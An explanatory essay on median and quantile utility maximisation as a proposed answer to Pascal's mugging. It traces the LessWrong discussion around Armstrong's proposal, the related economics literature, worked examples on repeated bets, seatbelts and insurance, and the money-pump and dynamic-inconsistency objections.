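# Choosing by median or quantile utility as an answer to Pascal's mugging

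## What is Pascal's mugging, and why did Armstrong turn to the median?

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. A stranger asks for a small sum of money and, without offering evidence, promises an enormous reward for paying or threatens an enormous harm for refusing. Under the standard theory of rational choice, it seems the victim should pay, but most people who hear the story think the victim should not. To avoid this conclusion, Stuart Armstrong (2015) proposed in *Median utility rather than mean?*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, that a plan be judged by the median of its possible results rather than their average.

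The standard theory describes an option as a lottery, a set of possible outcomes, each with a probability. Each outcome has a utility, a number that is higher the better the outcome is for the agent. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of these utilities, weighted by the probabilities. A one-in-four chance of 100 units of utility, and otherwise nothing, has an expected utility of 25, so an agent that maximises expected utility prefers it to a guaranteed 20.

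Suppose that losing five dollars lowers the victim's utility by 5 units, and that the victim thinks there is a one in a quadrillion (10⁻¹⁵) chance that the stranger is telling the truth. A prize worth 10¹⁶ units adds 10¹⁶ × 10⁻¹⁵ = 10 units to the expected utility of paying. This is more than the 5 units lost, so the victim pays. A more sceptical victim, who puts the chance at 10⁻²⁰, would refuse this offer, but the stranger can just as easily promise 10²¹ units, and the victim would then pay.

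Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007) gave the problem its name. In it, a mugger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are Knuth's notation for very large numbers. 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents with that many threes in it, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still. Even if it is multiplied by a decimal with as many zeros after the point as the Bible has letters, followed by a 1, the product is still more or less 3↑↑↑↑3.

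Yudkowsky argued that, on one respectable account of probability, the probability of the mugger's claim does not fall as fast as the number in it rises. That account is Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that bases the prior probability of a hypothesis on the length of the shortest computer program that generates it, halving the probability for each extra bit. Short programs can generate gigantic numbers, and adding one more arrow to the number takes only a few more bits. This lowers the probability by a modest factor but raises the stakes by a vastly larger one. Yudkowsky was thinking of an AI built on such a method, which would act on the result of the calculation where a person would dismiss the mugger.

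The usual reply to Pascal's original wager is that for every god who rewards belief, one can imagine another who punishes it. That reply helps less here because the stakes are finite. The rival possibilities would have to cancel exactly, and any tiny difference left over would still outweigh every ordinary consideration. Yudkowsky had no solution he was satisfied with. Nick Bostrom retold the story in 2009 as a dialogue with Pascal as the victim. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022), a sequel to that dialogue, recounts the mugger's offer of 1,000 quadrillion days of happy life for Pascal's wallet. If the chance of the mugger delivering is one in a quadrillion, the expected gain is 1,000 days of happy life.

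The problem arises even without a mugger. An agent that takes every describable hypothesis seriously has already considered threats and prizes like his, and if its utilities have no upper limit, the average may not exist. Suppose a series of hypotheses has probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the utilities at stake are 4, 16, 64 and so on. The contributions to the average are 2, 4, 8 and so on, and their sum grows forever. If every second hypothesis involves a harm instead of a benefit, the running total goes 2, −2, 6, −10 and so on, and approaches no limit, not even infinity. Peter de Blanc proved in 2007 that for one class of unbounded utility functions, those that depend only on what the agent perceives, the expected utility of every action is undefined for an open-minded agent. *Against Expected Utility* (2015), a LessWrong post, uses this failure to converge against people who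 are willing to simply pay the mugger, arguing that nobody can follow expected utility when the average isn't well defined.

### Why expected utility is hard to give up

Expected utility is widely accepted because of a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The theorem starts from four axioms about preferences between lotteries, which Armstrong (2009) sets out in *Expected utility without the independence axiom* as follows.

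- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if A is better than B, then a chance of A, with C otherwise, is better than the same chance of B, with C otherwise.

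An agent that obeys all four axioms chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. We derive its utilities from its choices between gambles. If it is indifferent between B for certain and a gamble that yields A with probability p and C otherwise, then u(B) = p·u(A) + (1 − p)·u(C). The axioms do not fix how high utilities can go, so an agent whose utilities have a low enough ceiling can obey all four and keep its five dollars.

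Independence is the most disputed of the four axioms. Its practical defence is that an agent that violates it may be open to a money pump, a series of trades that the agent accepts one by one but that together leave it with what it started with, minus some cash.

### The median and other quantiles

The median of a lottery is a level that the outcome has at least a 50% chance of reaching and at least a 50% chance of not exceeding. Consider this lottery:

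| Utility | Probability | Chance of this much or less |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 30% | 60% |
| 20 | 30% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 100% |

The median is 10 because the chance of getting 10 or more is 70% and the chance of getting 10 or less is 60%. The mean is 109, and nine-tenths of the outcomes fall far below it. If the 1,000 is changed to a million, the mean jumps to 100,009 while the median stays at 10.

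Other quantiles work the same way at other heights. For a number t between 0 and 1, the t-quantile is the lowest level x for which the chance of an outcome at or below x is at least t. In the table the 0.25-quantile is 0, the 0.75-quantile is 20 and the 0.95-quantile is 1,000. The median is the 0.5-quantile. (In a fair coin toss between 0 and 10 every level from 0 to 10 meets the first definition of a median, and the quantile convention picks the lowest, 0.)

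A median maximiser is an agent that picks the option with the highest median utility. It needs to know only which outcomes are better than others (an ordinal ranking), while an agent that maximises the mean also needs to know by how much (cardinal utilities). As Armstrong noted, the median rule satisfies completeness and transitivity but violates continuity and independence. Continuity fails, for example, when A is worth 10, B is worth 5 and C is worth 0. Any mixture of A and C has a median of either 10 or 0, so no mixture is exactly as good as B.

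### From aggregation to the median

Armstrong came to the median after six years of writing about the problem, and he began as a defender of expected utility. *Expected utility without the independence axiom* replaces independence with two milder conditions. An agent should value a lottery whose results cluster tightly around their mean almost as much as getting that mean for certain, and it should not love risk for its own sake. Armstrong argues that expected utility then "sneaks in via aggregation" when the agent faces many lotteries. Suppose there are n independent lotteries, each with a mean of at least some positive β and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) below K. The means add up to at least nβ, but the standard deviation of the total stays below K√n, because independent ups and downs partly cancel. With β = 1 and K = 10, a hundred lotteries have a total of about 100,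 give or take as much as 100. A million lotteries have a total of about a million, give or take 10,000. At that point refusing any sizeable share of the lotteries means turning down a nearly certain gain, so the agent must accept almost all of them, much as an agent maximising expected utility would.

The argument is sound, but it requires a very large n. In the numerical example above, paying has a standard deviation of about 3 × 10⁸ units and a net expected gain of 5. About 4 × 10¹⁵ independent muggings are needed before the total's mean is as large as its standard deviation. If instead every mugger's honesty depends on the same fact, such as whether the world is a simulation, then they all pay out or none do, and repetition does little to reduce the standard deviation relative to the mean.

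In November of the same year, Armstrong (2009) argued in *In conclusion* that expected utility is right for nearly all decisions, because nearly all decisions belong to a long series. A one-shot Pascal's mugging does not, and there "expected utility is just another choice, rather than a logical necessity". He gave the example of a charity he supported, the Singularity Institute. He estimated that the value of its budget grew much faster than linearly with cash, so expected utility would recommend spending its income on lottery tickets with a triple-rollover jackpot, but he would have been very disappointed if the institute had done so.

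For such extreme cases he favoured a rule that penalises "monstrously large standard deviations", as long as these are rare. He gave no formula. The obvious one, subtracting a fixed fraction of the standard deviation from the mean, may make an agent refuse the mugger's prize even when it is free, because a tiny chance of a vast gain has a vast standard deviation even when there is nothing to lose. Any rule based on the standard deviation also requires cardinal utilities and a distribution whose standard deviation is finite.

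In July 2014 he tried a different approach, which he called unlosing agents. Such an agent starts with preferences as muddled as a person's, incomplete and sometimes circular, and has one overriding instruction not to lose pointlessly. Someone who prefers Oakland to San Francisco, San Jose to Oakland and San Francisco to San Jose could spend a fortune on taxis going round in a circle. An unlosing agent remembers where it has been, notices the circle and stays put. It settles its preferences as choices arise instead of working out a full utility function in advance. The more varied its choices, the more it resembles an expected utility maximiser.

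A forward-looking version would also consider the choices it expects to face. If it expected a few thousand Pascal's muggings in its life, it could refuse them all, but if it saw a serious risk of an astronomical number, it would pay. Armstrong explained that, in conventional terms, its utility function is unbounded in worlds full of muggers and bounded in the others. Readers objected that an agent whose utility function depends on which choices come up still violates independence if one compares its behaviour across possible worlds. That is true, but Armstrong argued, then and later, that nobody can take money from an agent through choices it never faces.

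The median entered the discussion in March 2015, in a comment on a LessWrong open thread. The commenter was almost certainly the user Houshalter, who told Armstrong that September, "I posted this exact idea a few months ago." The commenter blamed the mugging on the use of the average, which a single outlier can distort, and asked why one should not choose the action whose median future is best. The commenter also acknowledged that a median maximiser would pass up a one-dollar ticket with a 20% chance of winning millions, unless it expected many such tickets and committed beforehand to buying them.

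Another user, Vaniver (2015), replied in *Vaniver comments on Open thread, Mar. 2* that the question rests on a confusion, since utility is by definition the thing whose expected value one maximises. In Vaniver's sense, a utility of a trillion just describes which gambles the agent would accept, so an agent that refuses the mugger does not assign the prize that utility. The proposer instead used "utility" to mean a measure of how good an outcome is, such as the number of lives saved. That measure can be fixed before considering any gambles, so there is a real question about how to use it when choosing between them.

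The proposer supported it with an example about tickets. Each ticket carries a 1% risk of immediate death and adds to the holder's lifespan, and the additions grow so fast that the next ticket always has a positive expected value. An expected utility maximiser therefore keeps buying, and after a thousand tickets its chance of being alive is about one in 23,000.

Questions from Kaj Sotala, another LessWrong writer, prompted Armstrong's post of 8 September 2015. Sotala was working on his own proposal to ignore probabilities below a threshold. Armstrong had the agent rank whole policies by their median utility, once, at the start. An agent following this rule rejects an isolated mugging without needing additional rules, and it can use the median even where the mean is undefined or infinite. His examples were the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with tails so heavy that it has no mean,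 and a version of the St Petersburg game, which pays 2ⁿ units if a coin first lands heads on toss n. Each possible value of n adds 1 to the game's expected utility, making it infinite, but the median payoff is 2. A day later, in *Mean of quantiles*, Armstrong (2015) took up a comment by Houshalter and suggested averaging several quantiles as a compromise with the mean.

One of the first commenters on that second post asked "Why reinvent the wheel?" and pointed to the statistical literature. Economics had an even closer precedent. In 1988, Charles Manski studied agents who maximise a quantile of utility, including their attitudes to risk. Rostek (2010), in *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory*, then gave quantile maximisation an axiomatic foundation, roughly as von Neumann and Morgenstern had done for maximising the mean. She stated five axioms on preferences and proved that an agent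 satisfies them exactly when it ranks its options by one fixed quantile, given some ordinal utility function and its own beliefs about the likelihood of events. The agent's preferences determine which quantile it uses. Unless that quantile is the lowest or the highest, they also determine a unique probability measure for its beliefs.

Under the central axiom, each option has a pivotal event. The agent is indifferent to changes in the outcomes outside that event, as long as the better ones stay at least as good as the pivotal outcome and the worse ones stay no better than it. Rostek describes this as "pick a typical outcome and discard the tails". At t = 0, the agent considers only the worst outcome it thinks possible, and at t = 1 only the best. In between, a higher t means the agent tolerates more downside risk. Rostek was interested in the rule for practical reasons, such as data with heavy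 tails and outcomes like school grades that have an order but no scale. She also warned against using it where the spread of outcomes matters, which counts against it as a general theory of choice.

Armstrong's summary was that a median maximiser "will expect to win" and a mean maximiser "will win in expectation". The first phrase needs some care, because a median maximiser secures only the highest level that it has at least an even chance of reaching. *Against Expected Utility* describes the median as the method that does best most often, which is not quite right. Suppose one option gives 10 with probability 51% and otherwise 0, and another, independent of it, gives 9 with probability 51% and otherwise 11. The first has the higher median, but the second turns out better about 74% of the time.

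The two readings agree in the mugging. The agent that pays gains 5 units on average, but loses 5 units in all but one case in a quadrillion. *On expected utility, part 2*, a later essay defending the mean, starts from the same discomfort and asks why anyone should accept "predictably losing" when the case will come up only once.

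## Does a median maximiser refuse the mugger and still take sensible precautions?

A median maximiser that meets a single mugger keeps its money, whatever the mugger promises. Refusing leaves its utility at 0. Paying costs 5 units and brings the prize with probability p, so the agent ends at −5 with probability 1 − p. If p is below one half, the median utility of paying is −5, whether the prize is 10¹⁶ units or 3↑↑↑↑3. If the mugger instead threatens harm, and the probability that it follows a refusal is below one half, the median utility of refusing is still 0, so the agent still refuses.

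The probability p that the mugger is honest doesn't matter either, so long as it is below one half. An agent that puts p at 49% still keeps its five dollars, even if the prize is a cure for every disease.

### When repeated muggings pay

*Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* explains that someone who accepts every bet with a good average payout will tend to end up with the average payout, even if the bets all differ. Repetition also affects a median maximiser's choices, but only once there is enough of it.

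Suppose n strangers make the same offer, each independently honest with probability p, and the agent pays them all. It wins at least one prize with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Once this probability exceeds one half, the median outcome includes a prize, and the agent prefers paying to refusing if the prize is worth more than the n payments. The threshold is n = ln 2 / −ln(1 − p), which is about 0.693/p for small p. If p is one in a million, the agent needs 693,147 offers. If a million strangers make the offer, it pays 693,147 of them and refuses the rest, because the median outcome includes a second prize only after about 1.68 million payments.

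Armstrong thinks a median maximiser should accept when there are enough independent muggings, "for stupidly large values of 'enough'". Alex Mennen replied in the comments that paying a billion muggers isn't an option for someone who doesn't have five billion dollars. At odds of one in a quadrillion, the agent would start paying only at about 693 trillion offers, which would cost about 3.5 quadrillion dollars at five dollars each. If the strangers are instead either all honest or all lying, the chance of winning anything is the same as with a single offer, and the agent never pays.

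### Outcomes without numbers and lotteries without means

The median rule needs only an ordinal ranking, so an agent that can rank the rewards can compare lotteries even when some rewards are infinite. Rostek's *Quantile Maximization* lists this ordinality and robustness to extreme outcomes among the properties that expected utility lacks.

The drawback is that the agent ignores how bad the bad outcomes are. A commenter called Lumifer imagined a policy with three possible outcomes: one pony, two ponies, or the conversion of the universe into paperclips. If they are equally likely, the median outcome is one pony, so the agent values the policy as much as a guaranteed pony.

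The median also exists where the mean does not. A Cauchy lottery has no expected utility, and neither does a second lottery that adds one unit to every outcome of the first. Expected utility therefore cannot rank them, but the second lottery's median is exactly one unit higher. In the St Petersburg game, the chance of winning 2 is one half and the chance of winning 4 or more is also one half, so any value from 2 to 4 is a median, though the quantile convention picks 2.

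One commenter replied that a real casino could only offer a finite version of the game, which has a finite mean. Houshalter answered that the finite game is troubling enough. If it stops after 40 tosses and pays nothing when no head has appeared, its expected value is 40 units, so an expected utility maximiser would pay up to 40 units to play. But the chance of winning more than that is only about one in 32. A median maximiser would pay less than 2 units.

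### Choosing a whole policy at once

So far the agent has treated the muggings as a group. It can also treat everything it will ever do as a single choice, which Armstrong calls an "ultra-choice". Before learning which situations it will face, the agent ranks whole policies by the median utility of the lives they could lead to. Mennen compared this to updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses its policy from its initial beliefs and does not revise it as evidence comes in.

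*Against Expected Utility* adds that such an agent would do well in Newcomb's problem, where a reliable predictor puts money in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave a second, open box alone. The best policy is therefore to take only the closed box. But this benefit comes from choosing policies, so an agent that ranked policies by their mean utility would get it too.

Armstrong also likes the ultra-choice because, like his unlosing agents, a median maximiser needs to settle only the comparisons that its likely choices require. It could prefer a small, very happy population to a huge, barely happy one, and ignore the paradoxes this might cause in choices that never arise. Whether choosing policies also protects it from inconsistency is a separate question. The ultra-choice matters for the mugging because pooling a lifetime of choices can bring the median close to the mean.

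### How far apart can the median and the mean be?

Let X be the utility that a policy leads to, with mean μ, median m and standard deviation σ. Armstrong relies on the following bound, where E stands for the average:

|μ − m| = |E(X − m)| ≤ E|X − m| ≤ E|X − μ| ≤ σ

The first inequality holds because positive and negative differences can cancel in E(X − m) but not in E|X − m|. The second holds because the median minimises the average distance to the outcomes. Moving away from the median takes the point further from at least half of the probability and closer to at most half. E|X − μ| is the mean absolute deviation, which can't exceed the standard deviation because squaring gives extra weight to large differences.

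Suppose a lottery has a 30% chance each of 0, 10 and 20 and a 10% chance of 1,000. Its mean is 109 and its median is 10, a difference of 99. This is well below both the mean absolute deviation of 178 and the standard deviation of 297, so the bound holds.

A median maximiser can't do much worse on average than an expected utility maximiser unless the outcomes are widely spread. Suppose policy A has the highest mean and policy B the highest median. A's median is at most one standard deviation below A's mean, and B's median is at least as high as A's. B's mean is at most one standard deviation below B's median. So choosing B over A lowers expected utility by at most the sum of the two policies' standard deviations.

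Armstrong first stated his bound on the gap between median and mean using the standard deviation. Lumifer objected that this may be infinite, so Armstrong switched to the mean absolute deviation, which is finite whenever the mean is. He had shown in 2009 that when many independent lotteries are added together, the spread of the total grows more slowly than its mean, so the gap becomes small compared with the total. This holds only if the spread of each lottery is limited. The average of a thousand independent Cauchy draws, for example, is as spread out as a single draw.

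### A bet refused once and accepted 97 times

To show the effect of repetition, Armstrong described a deal in which the agent pays £q and wins £1 with probability p, with utility equal to money. Let p be 0.1 and q be 0.05. Each deal is worth 5p on average, but 90% of the time the agent just loses its stake, so it refuses a single one. With more deals on offer, it picks the number with the best median:

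| Deals on offer | Deals accepted | Median gain (£) | Mean gain (£) | Mean gain if it accepted all (£) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 7 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 97 | 5.15 | 4.85 | 5.00 |
| 1,000 | 997 | 50.15 | 49.85 | 50.00 |

Seven deals are enough to make at least one win more likely than not. If offered 100 deals, the agent accepts only 97, because the median number of wins is already 10 and three more deals would cost £0.15 without raising it. Armstrong's general result is weaker but covers every case where p exceeds q. In those cases, the agent accepts at least n − 1/(p − q) of the n deals, which is 80 in this example, and its expected loss compared with a mean maximiser is less than £1.

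The agent also makes the opposite mistake, and repetition limits that too. It will pay 90p for a 51% chance of £1, which loses 39p on average. If it can take a hundred such deals, it still takes only one, since two would cost £1.80 and the median number of wins would still be one.

### Seatbelts

In *Quantile Maximization*, Rostek notes that an agent considering only the worst possible outcome "would not drive". A median maximiser would drive, but perhaps without a seatbelt. In Armstrong's example, each car journey has an independent 1/Ω chance of a death that a seatbelt would prevent, where Ω is a large number. Buckling up is a trivial but real inconvenience, and no number of these inconveniences is as bad as death. If the agent makes fewer than Ω/2 journeys in its life, its chance of such a death is below 50% even without a seatbelt, so never buckling up gives it the highest median utility.

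Armstrong calls this result ridiculous and blames it on considering seatbelts alone. People also have to look before crossing the street, keep away from the edges of tall buildings and avoid running around blindfolded. Suppose each of these choices carries the same risk and a lifetime contains ρ′Ω of them, with ρ′ well above 1. An agent that took no precautions would then probably die, so the median maximiser has to take some, roughly (ρ′ − 0.5)Ω by Armstrong's estimate.

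The 0.5 is an approximation that adds the risks together as if they could not overlap. With k unprotected choices, the agent survives with probability (1 − 1/Ω)ᵏ, which falls to one half when k is about 0.693Ω. The agent can therefore tolerate about 0.693 expected deaths (the number of unprotected choices times the risk of each). At 0.5 expected deaths, its chance of dying is only 39%. If Ω is a million and a lifetime contains two million such choices, the agent skips about 693,000 precautions and takes the other 1.31 million.

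Armstrong argued that this brings the agent's decisions close to those of an expected utility maximiser, and the share of precautions it skips does shrink as ρ′ grows. But he acknowledged that the results remain far apart. The expected utility maximiser removes all of these risks, while the median maximiser accepts a chance of death just below 50%.

Armstrong then added injuries to the example, assuming that light injuries also matter more than any number of trivial costs. The agent now has to keep its chance of a light injury or anything worse below 50%. If every unprotected choice is a hundred times as likely to cause a light injury as a death, this keeps the agent's chance of dying below about 0.7%. Armstrong expected the agent to become more careful still if several injuries were worse than one.

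Mennen objected that a median maximiser has no reason to prefer an injury to a death. A policy whose only risk is a 49% chance of death has the same median utility as one whose only risk is a 49% chance of light injury, if the two are the same in the remaining 51% of cases. Making an outcome in the bottom half worse does not change the median. Mennen added that house insurance would be worthless to the agent for the same reason.

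I think the objection succeeds against the example as Armstrong gave it. The risk of injury leads the agent to guard against death only when the same precautions prevent both. Suppose one set of risks produces 0.3 expected deaths and another produces 2 expected light injuries, with separate precautions for each. If the precautions against injury are cheaper, the agent will keep the expected total of deaths and injuries below 0.693 by preventing most of the injuries, which leaves it with a 26% chance of death.

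### What uncertainty about the rest of life changes

All these examples have only a few distinct outcomes, so a small risk either moves the median from one outcome to another or has no effect on it. Mennen noticed that this changes if the agent is already very uncertain how well its life will go. A 49% chance of death then matters a great deal, because the median outcome drops to one where the agent survives but does worse than in 50 out of 51 cases of survival.

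Neither Mennen nor Armstrong turned this into a formula, so the derivation that follows is new and not theirs. Let F(x) be the chance that the rest of life has a utility of x or less, with median m and density f (the probability per unit of utility). Now add an independent loss of size L that strikes with a small probability p. The chance of ending at x or below becomes (1 − p)F(x) + pF(x + L), and the new median, m − d, is the point where this equals one half. Since d is small, F(m − d) is about 1/2 − f(m)d, and F(m − d + L) is about F(m + L). Substituting these and dropping the product of p and d gives

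d ≈ p(F(m + L) − 1/2) / f(m)

The bracket is the share of lives between m and m + L, which the loss would move from above the old median to below it. For small losses this share is about f(m)L, so the median falls by about pL, just as the mean does. For huge losses the share can't exceed one half, so the median falls by at most p/(2f(m)). If the rest of life follows a normal distribution, that limit is about 1.25p standard deviations.

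Suppose the standard deviation is a million units, with a unit worth a dollar as before, and the agent faces a one-in-ten-million chance of a loss:

| Size of the loss (units) | Fall in the mean | Fall in the median |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 million | 0.10 | 0.086 |
| 10 million | 1.00 | 0.125 |
| 10¹⁶ | 1 billion | 0.125 |

Even if it faced no other dangers, this agent would buckle its seatbelt to avoid a one-in-ten-million chance of death, provided the trouble of doing so was less bad than losing about 12.5 cents.

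By symmetry, a small chance of a huge gain can raise the median by up to the same limit, so the agent will pay a mugger something. At odds of one in a quadrillion, it will pay at most about a billionth of a dollar, however large the prize. To get five dollars, the mugger must persuade the agent that the odds are better than about one in 250,000. The agent behaves much like one with a bounded utility function, except that the limit comes from its uncertainty about the rest of its life.

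This answers part of Mennen's earlier complaint that a median maximiser can't distinguish an isolated seatbelt decision from an isolated mugging. With enough background uncertainty, the agent can tell them apart by their probabilities. It still can't tell a terrible loss from a far more terrible one, which is partly why Mennen remained unconvinced. The formula also assumes that the loss is independent of everything else, but some decisions matter only in lives that are already going very well or very badly.

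Mennen also found it odd that the agent's attitude to death still changes abruptly at 50%. The formula above doesn't apply to larger risks, but the median can be calculated exactly if death is worse than every other outcome. Under the same bell curve, a 10% chance of death lowers the median by 0.14 standard deviations, a 40% chance by 0.97 and a 49% chance by 2.06. At 50% the median outcome is death. So the agent has a growing reason to stop well short of 50%, which it didn't have in the seatbelt example.

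To handle rare events that matter more than their rank suggests, Armstrong proposed adding hypothetical choices to the ones the agent expects to face. If these spread out the agent's prospects, they raise the limit p/(2f(m)), and the agent takes more care to avoid unlikely disasters. But the same limit sets the most it will pay a mugger, so doubling the standard deviation doubles the limit in both cases. Mennen warned that an agent whose rule is too similar to maximising the mean might end up paying the mugger.

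## What does the median rule get wrong, and can it be defended?

A median maximiser can refuse a mugger because it ignores how good its best outcomes are, but it also ignores how bad its worst outcomes are, as long as their combined probability stays below one half. This leads to bad decisions even in single choices, and over a series of choices it can make the agent change its mind in ways that someone else can exploit.

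### Dominated lotteries

One lottery stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to exceed any given level, and more likely to exceed some level. A median maximiser never strictly prefers the dominated lottery, because the dominant one is no more likely to end at or below any given level, so its median is at least as high. *Portfolio Selection under Median and Quantile Maximization* (He, Jiang and Kou, 2020) cites Christopher Chambers's converse result that any rule that respects dominance in this weak sense and uses only the order of the outcomes must rank lotteries by a quantile.

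But the agent can be indifferent between two lotteries when one dominates the other. For example, a lottery with a 60% chance of 10 and a 40% chance of 0 has a median of 10, and so does a lottery with a 60% chance of 10 and a 40% chance of −1,000.

A tie-breaker, such as choosing the higher mean when the medians are equal, only fixes exact ties. If a unit is worth a dollar and the second lottery pays a penny more in its 60% branch, its median rises to 10.01 and the agent chooses it. The second lottery is no longer dominated, since only it can pay more than 10, but the agent gives up 400 units on average to gain 0.006.

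Lumifer's policy of risking a universe of paperclips for a pony or two has the same problem. Under the median rule, it ties with a guaranteed pony, and an agent would prefer it if its ponies came with ribbons. Lumifer explained that the median is robust because it is unaffected by outliers, which may be a bad property when the outliers are what matters.

Houshalter wasn't sure it would be a mistake to skip the seatbelt on the only car journey of one's life, since skipping it nearly always turns out better. Mennen replied with a button that has a 49% chance of killing the agent and otherwise pays $5. An agent that follows the median rule and will only ever make this one decision presses the button, because the median result is $5. Houshalter agreed that the median is not the best possible rule, but hoped for a rule better than both the median and the mean.

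Mennen's example also has to assume that the agent is almost certain how well the rest of its life will go, and an agent with only one decision to make may still be very unsure of that. By the earlier bell-curve calculation, a 49% chance of death lowers the agent's median outcome by about 2.06 standard deviations. The agent therefore presses only if the standard deviation of the value of the rest of its life is below about $2.43, and hardly anyone is that certain about the future.

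Armstrong thought it trivial to construct single choices that the median rule gets wrong, but he cared about how the rule performs over a lifetime. Mennen answered that a procedure that fails easy problems in isolation can't be trusted with harder ones. Refusing the mugger is weak evidence for the median rule, since choosing at random would also lead to refusal half the time.

### Is insurance worthless?

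Mennen meant his claim about house insurance to show a mistake the agent would make in real life. Insurance raises the median only if the payout can lift the agent from below the median to above it. Mennen is right if the agent knows exactly how much it will own apart from the risk of fire, because a 1% risk then has no effect on the median. He is also right if a fire would leave the agent in the bottom half of its possible lives even with the payout.

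Now suppose that the agent's other wealth is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 200,000, and that a fire has an independent 1% chance of destroying the agent's house, worth 300,000. About 43% of the agent's possible lives lie between the median and 300,000 above it, so by the earlier formula for background uncertainty, the risk lowers the median by about 2,170. That is the most the agent will pay for full cover, and it is less than the expected loss of 3,000.

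This agent therefore places some value on insurance, but not enough to buy any. An insurer must charge more than 3,000 to cover its costs. People pay the extra because money matters more to them when they have little of it, but this can't motivate a median maximiser. De Castro, Galvao and Nunes (2025) explain in *Dynamic economics with quantile preferences* that the curvature of the utility function doesn't affect how a quantile ranks one-off lotteries.

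Larger losses make the problem worse. The agent would pay only about 2,500 to insure against a 1% chance of losing 3 million, even though the expected loss is 30,000. If the fire also causes uninsurable harm that is as bad for the agent as losing another 300,000, insurance on the house is worth only about 330 to the agent.

### How to take money from a median maximiser

The median rule violates the independence axiom. Suppose A gives 5 units for sure, and B gives a 60% chance of 10 units and otherwise nothing. The agent prefers B, because its median is 10 and A's is 5. Now suppose there is first a 40% chance that the game ends with 0. A then gives 5 with probability 60%, so its median is still 5, but B gives 10 with probability 36%, so its median is 0. The agent therefore prefers A before it learns whether the game continues, and switches to B if it does.

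This happens because the agent can ignore bad outcomes only up to a total probability of one half. The early ending has a 40% probability, and B's further 24% chance of paying nothing brings the total to 64%. Once the game continues, the agent recalculates and can again ignore up to half of the remaining probability, so it can ignore B's 40% chance of failure.

Suppose the agent starts with B and can pay 1 unit to swap between A and B, both before and after it learns whether the game continues. If it re-evaluates at each step, it first pays to swap B for A, which raises its median from 0 to 4. If the game continues, it pays to swap back to B, which raises its median from 4 to 8.

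| What happens | Probability | Result of keeping B | Result of swapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| The game ends early | 40% | 0 | −1 |
| The game continues and B pays | 36% | 10 | 8 |
| The game continues and B doesn't pay | 24% | 0 | −2 |

The agent is worse off in every case than if it had kept B. The exploiter could charge almost 5 units for each swap, which would add up to nearly the whole prize.

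This is dynamic inconsistency: the agent makes a plan and later prefers to depart from it, though nothing unforeseen has happened. De Castro and Galvao (2018) proved in *Dynamic Quantile Models of Rational Behavior* that the preference can even reverse no matter what the agent learns. An example for the median uses two lotteries that depend on a fair coin. After heads, C pays 10 with probability 60% and otherwise nothing, while D pays 9 for sure. After tails, C pays 1 for sure, while D pays 9 with probability 40% and otherwise nothing. C has the higher median after heads (10 against 9) and after tails (1 against 0), but D has the higher median before the toss (9 against 1).

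An agent can also hurt itself without anyone exploiting it. Xue Dong He and colleagues studied an investor who trades continuously and wants the highest median wealth at a fixed date. If the investor keeps re-optimising without noticing that its plans keep changing, the risk it takes grows without limit as the date approaches. Its median wealth ends up lower than that of an investor who foresees these changes and allows for them.

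### Choosing one policy and keeping to it

*Against Expected Utility* acknowledges that a naive median maximiser makes inconsistent decisions and proposes choosing a whole policy instead. Armstrong and Houshalter both argued that an agent that chooses its policy once can't be money-pumped. In the example, such an agent pays 1 unit to swap B for A and then stays with A. This policy has a median of 4, compared with 0 for keeping B and −1 for swapping twice.

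The argument holds for any loss that occurs in every case. If a policy always leaves the agent at least 1 unit worse off than another available policy, its median is at least 1 unit lower, so the agent never chooses it. Armstrong said only that a policy open to pumping is "(almost) certainly inferior". The qualification matters because the median may not change if the agent loses money only in cases already in the bottom half, so the problem with dominated lotteries remains.

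A commenter called V_V objected that the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms were always about "one-shot decision making", so moving to policies fixes nothing. V_V is right about the axioms, because a policy leads to a lottery over outcomes and the median's ranking of these lotteries still violates independence. But Armstrong argued that the violation does no practical harm in a single choice. A median maximiser can still identify a best option, which an agent with circular preferences can't do even once.

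Mennen objected that the agent can still be inconsistent across possible worlds. His example, adapted here to lotteries A and B, has two worlds, with probabilities of 3/8 and 5/8. In the first, the agent receives A unless it pays 1 unit to have B instead. In the second, there is a 40% chance that it gets nothing, and otherwise it receives B unless it has paid 1 unit in advance for A. An agent that knows which world it is in pays in both. Across the two worlds, it has a 3/8 chance of getting A, a 3/8 chance of getting B and a 1/4 chance of getting neither, the same chances it would have had without paying.

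An agent that chose its policy before knowing which world it was in would avoid this, because not paying has a median of 5 and paying in both worlds has a median of 4. So the objection works only against agents that begin planning after they have learned something, as every real agent does. Armstrong replied that people have no ready-made utility functions and must construct them from experience, which makes some inconsistency between worlds unavoidable. Mennen answered that an agent whose wants depend on its options has tendencies to choose rather than preferences.

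### What an agent must give up to violate independence

In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond derived independence from conditions on how an agent behaves in decision trees, which are diagrams of successive choices and chance events. Grilo (2026), in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, gives an AI-written summary of the result, endorsed by Hammond. One condition is that at each choice the agent looks only at what is still possible. Another is that trees offering the same possible consequences must lead to the same results, however they are arranged. Together, these conditions make the agent carry out the plan it preferred at the start.

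The example with A and B shows why independence follows. An agent that prefers B to A and considers only what can still happen will choose B if the game continues. If it always carries out its plans, it must have planned on B from the start. It must therefore prefer B even when there is first a 40% chance of getting nothing. Hammond later derived independence again, from the requirement that an agent's plans avoid consequences it can predict it will regret.

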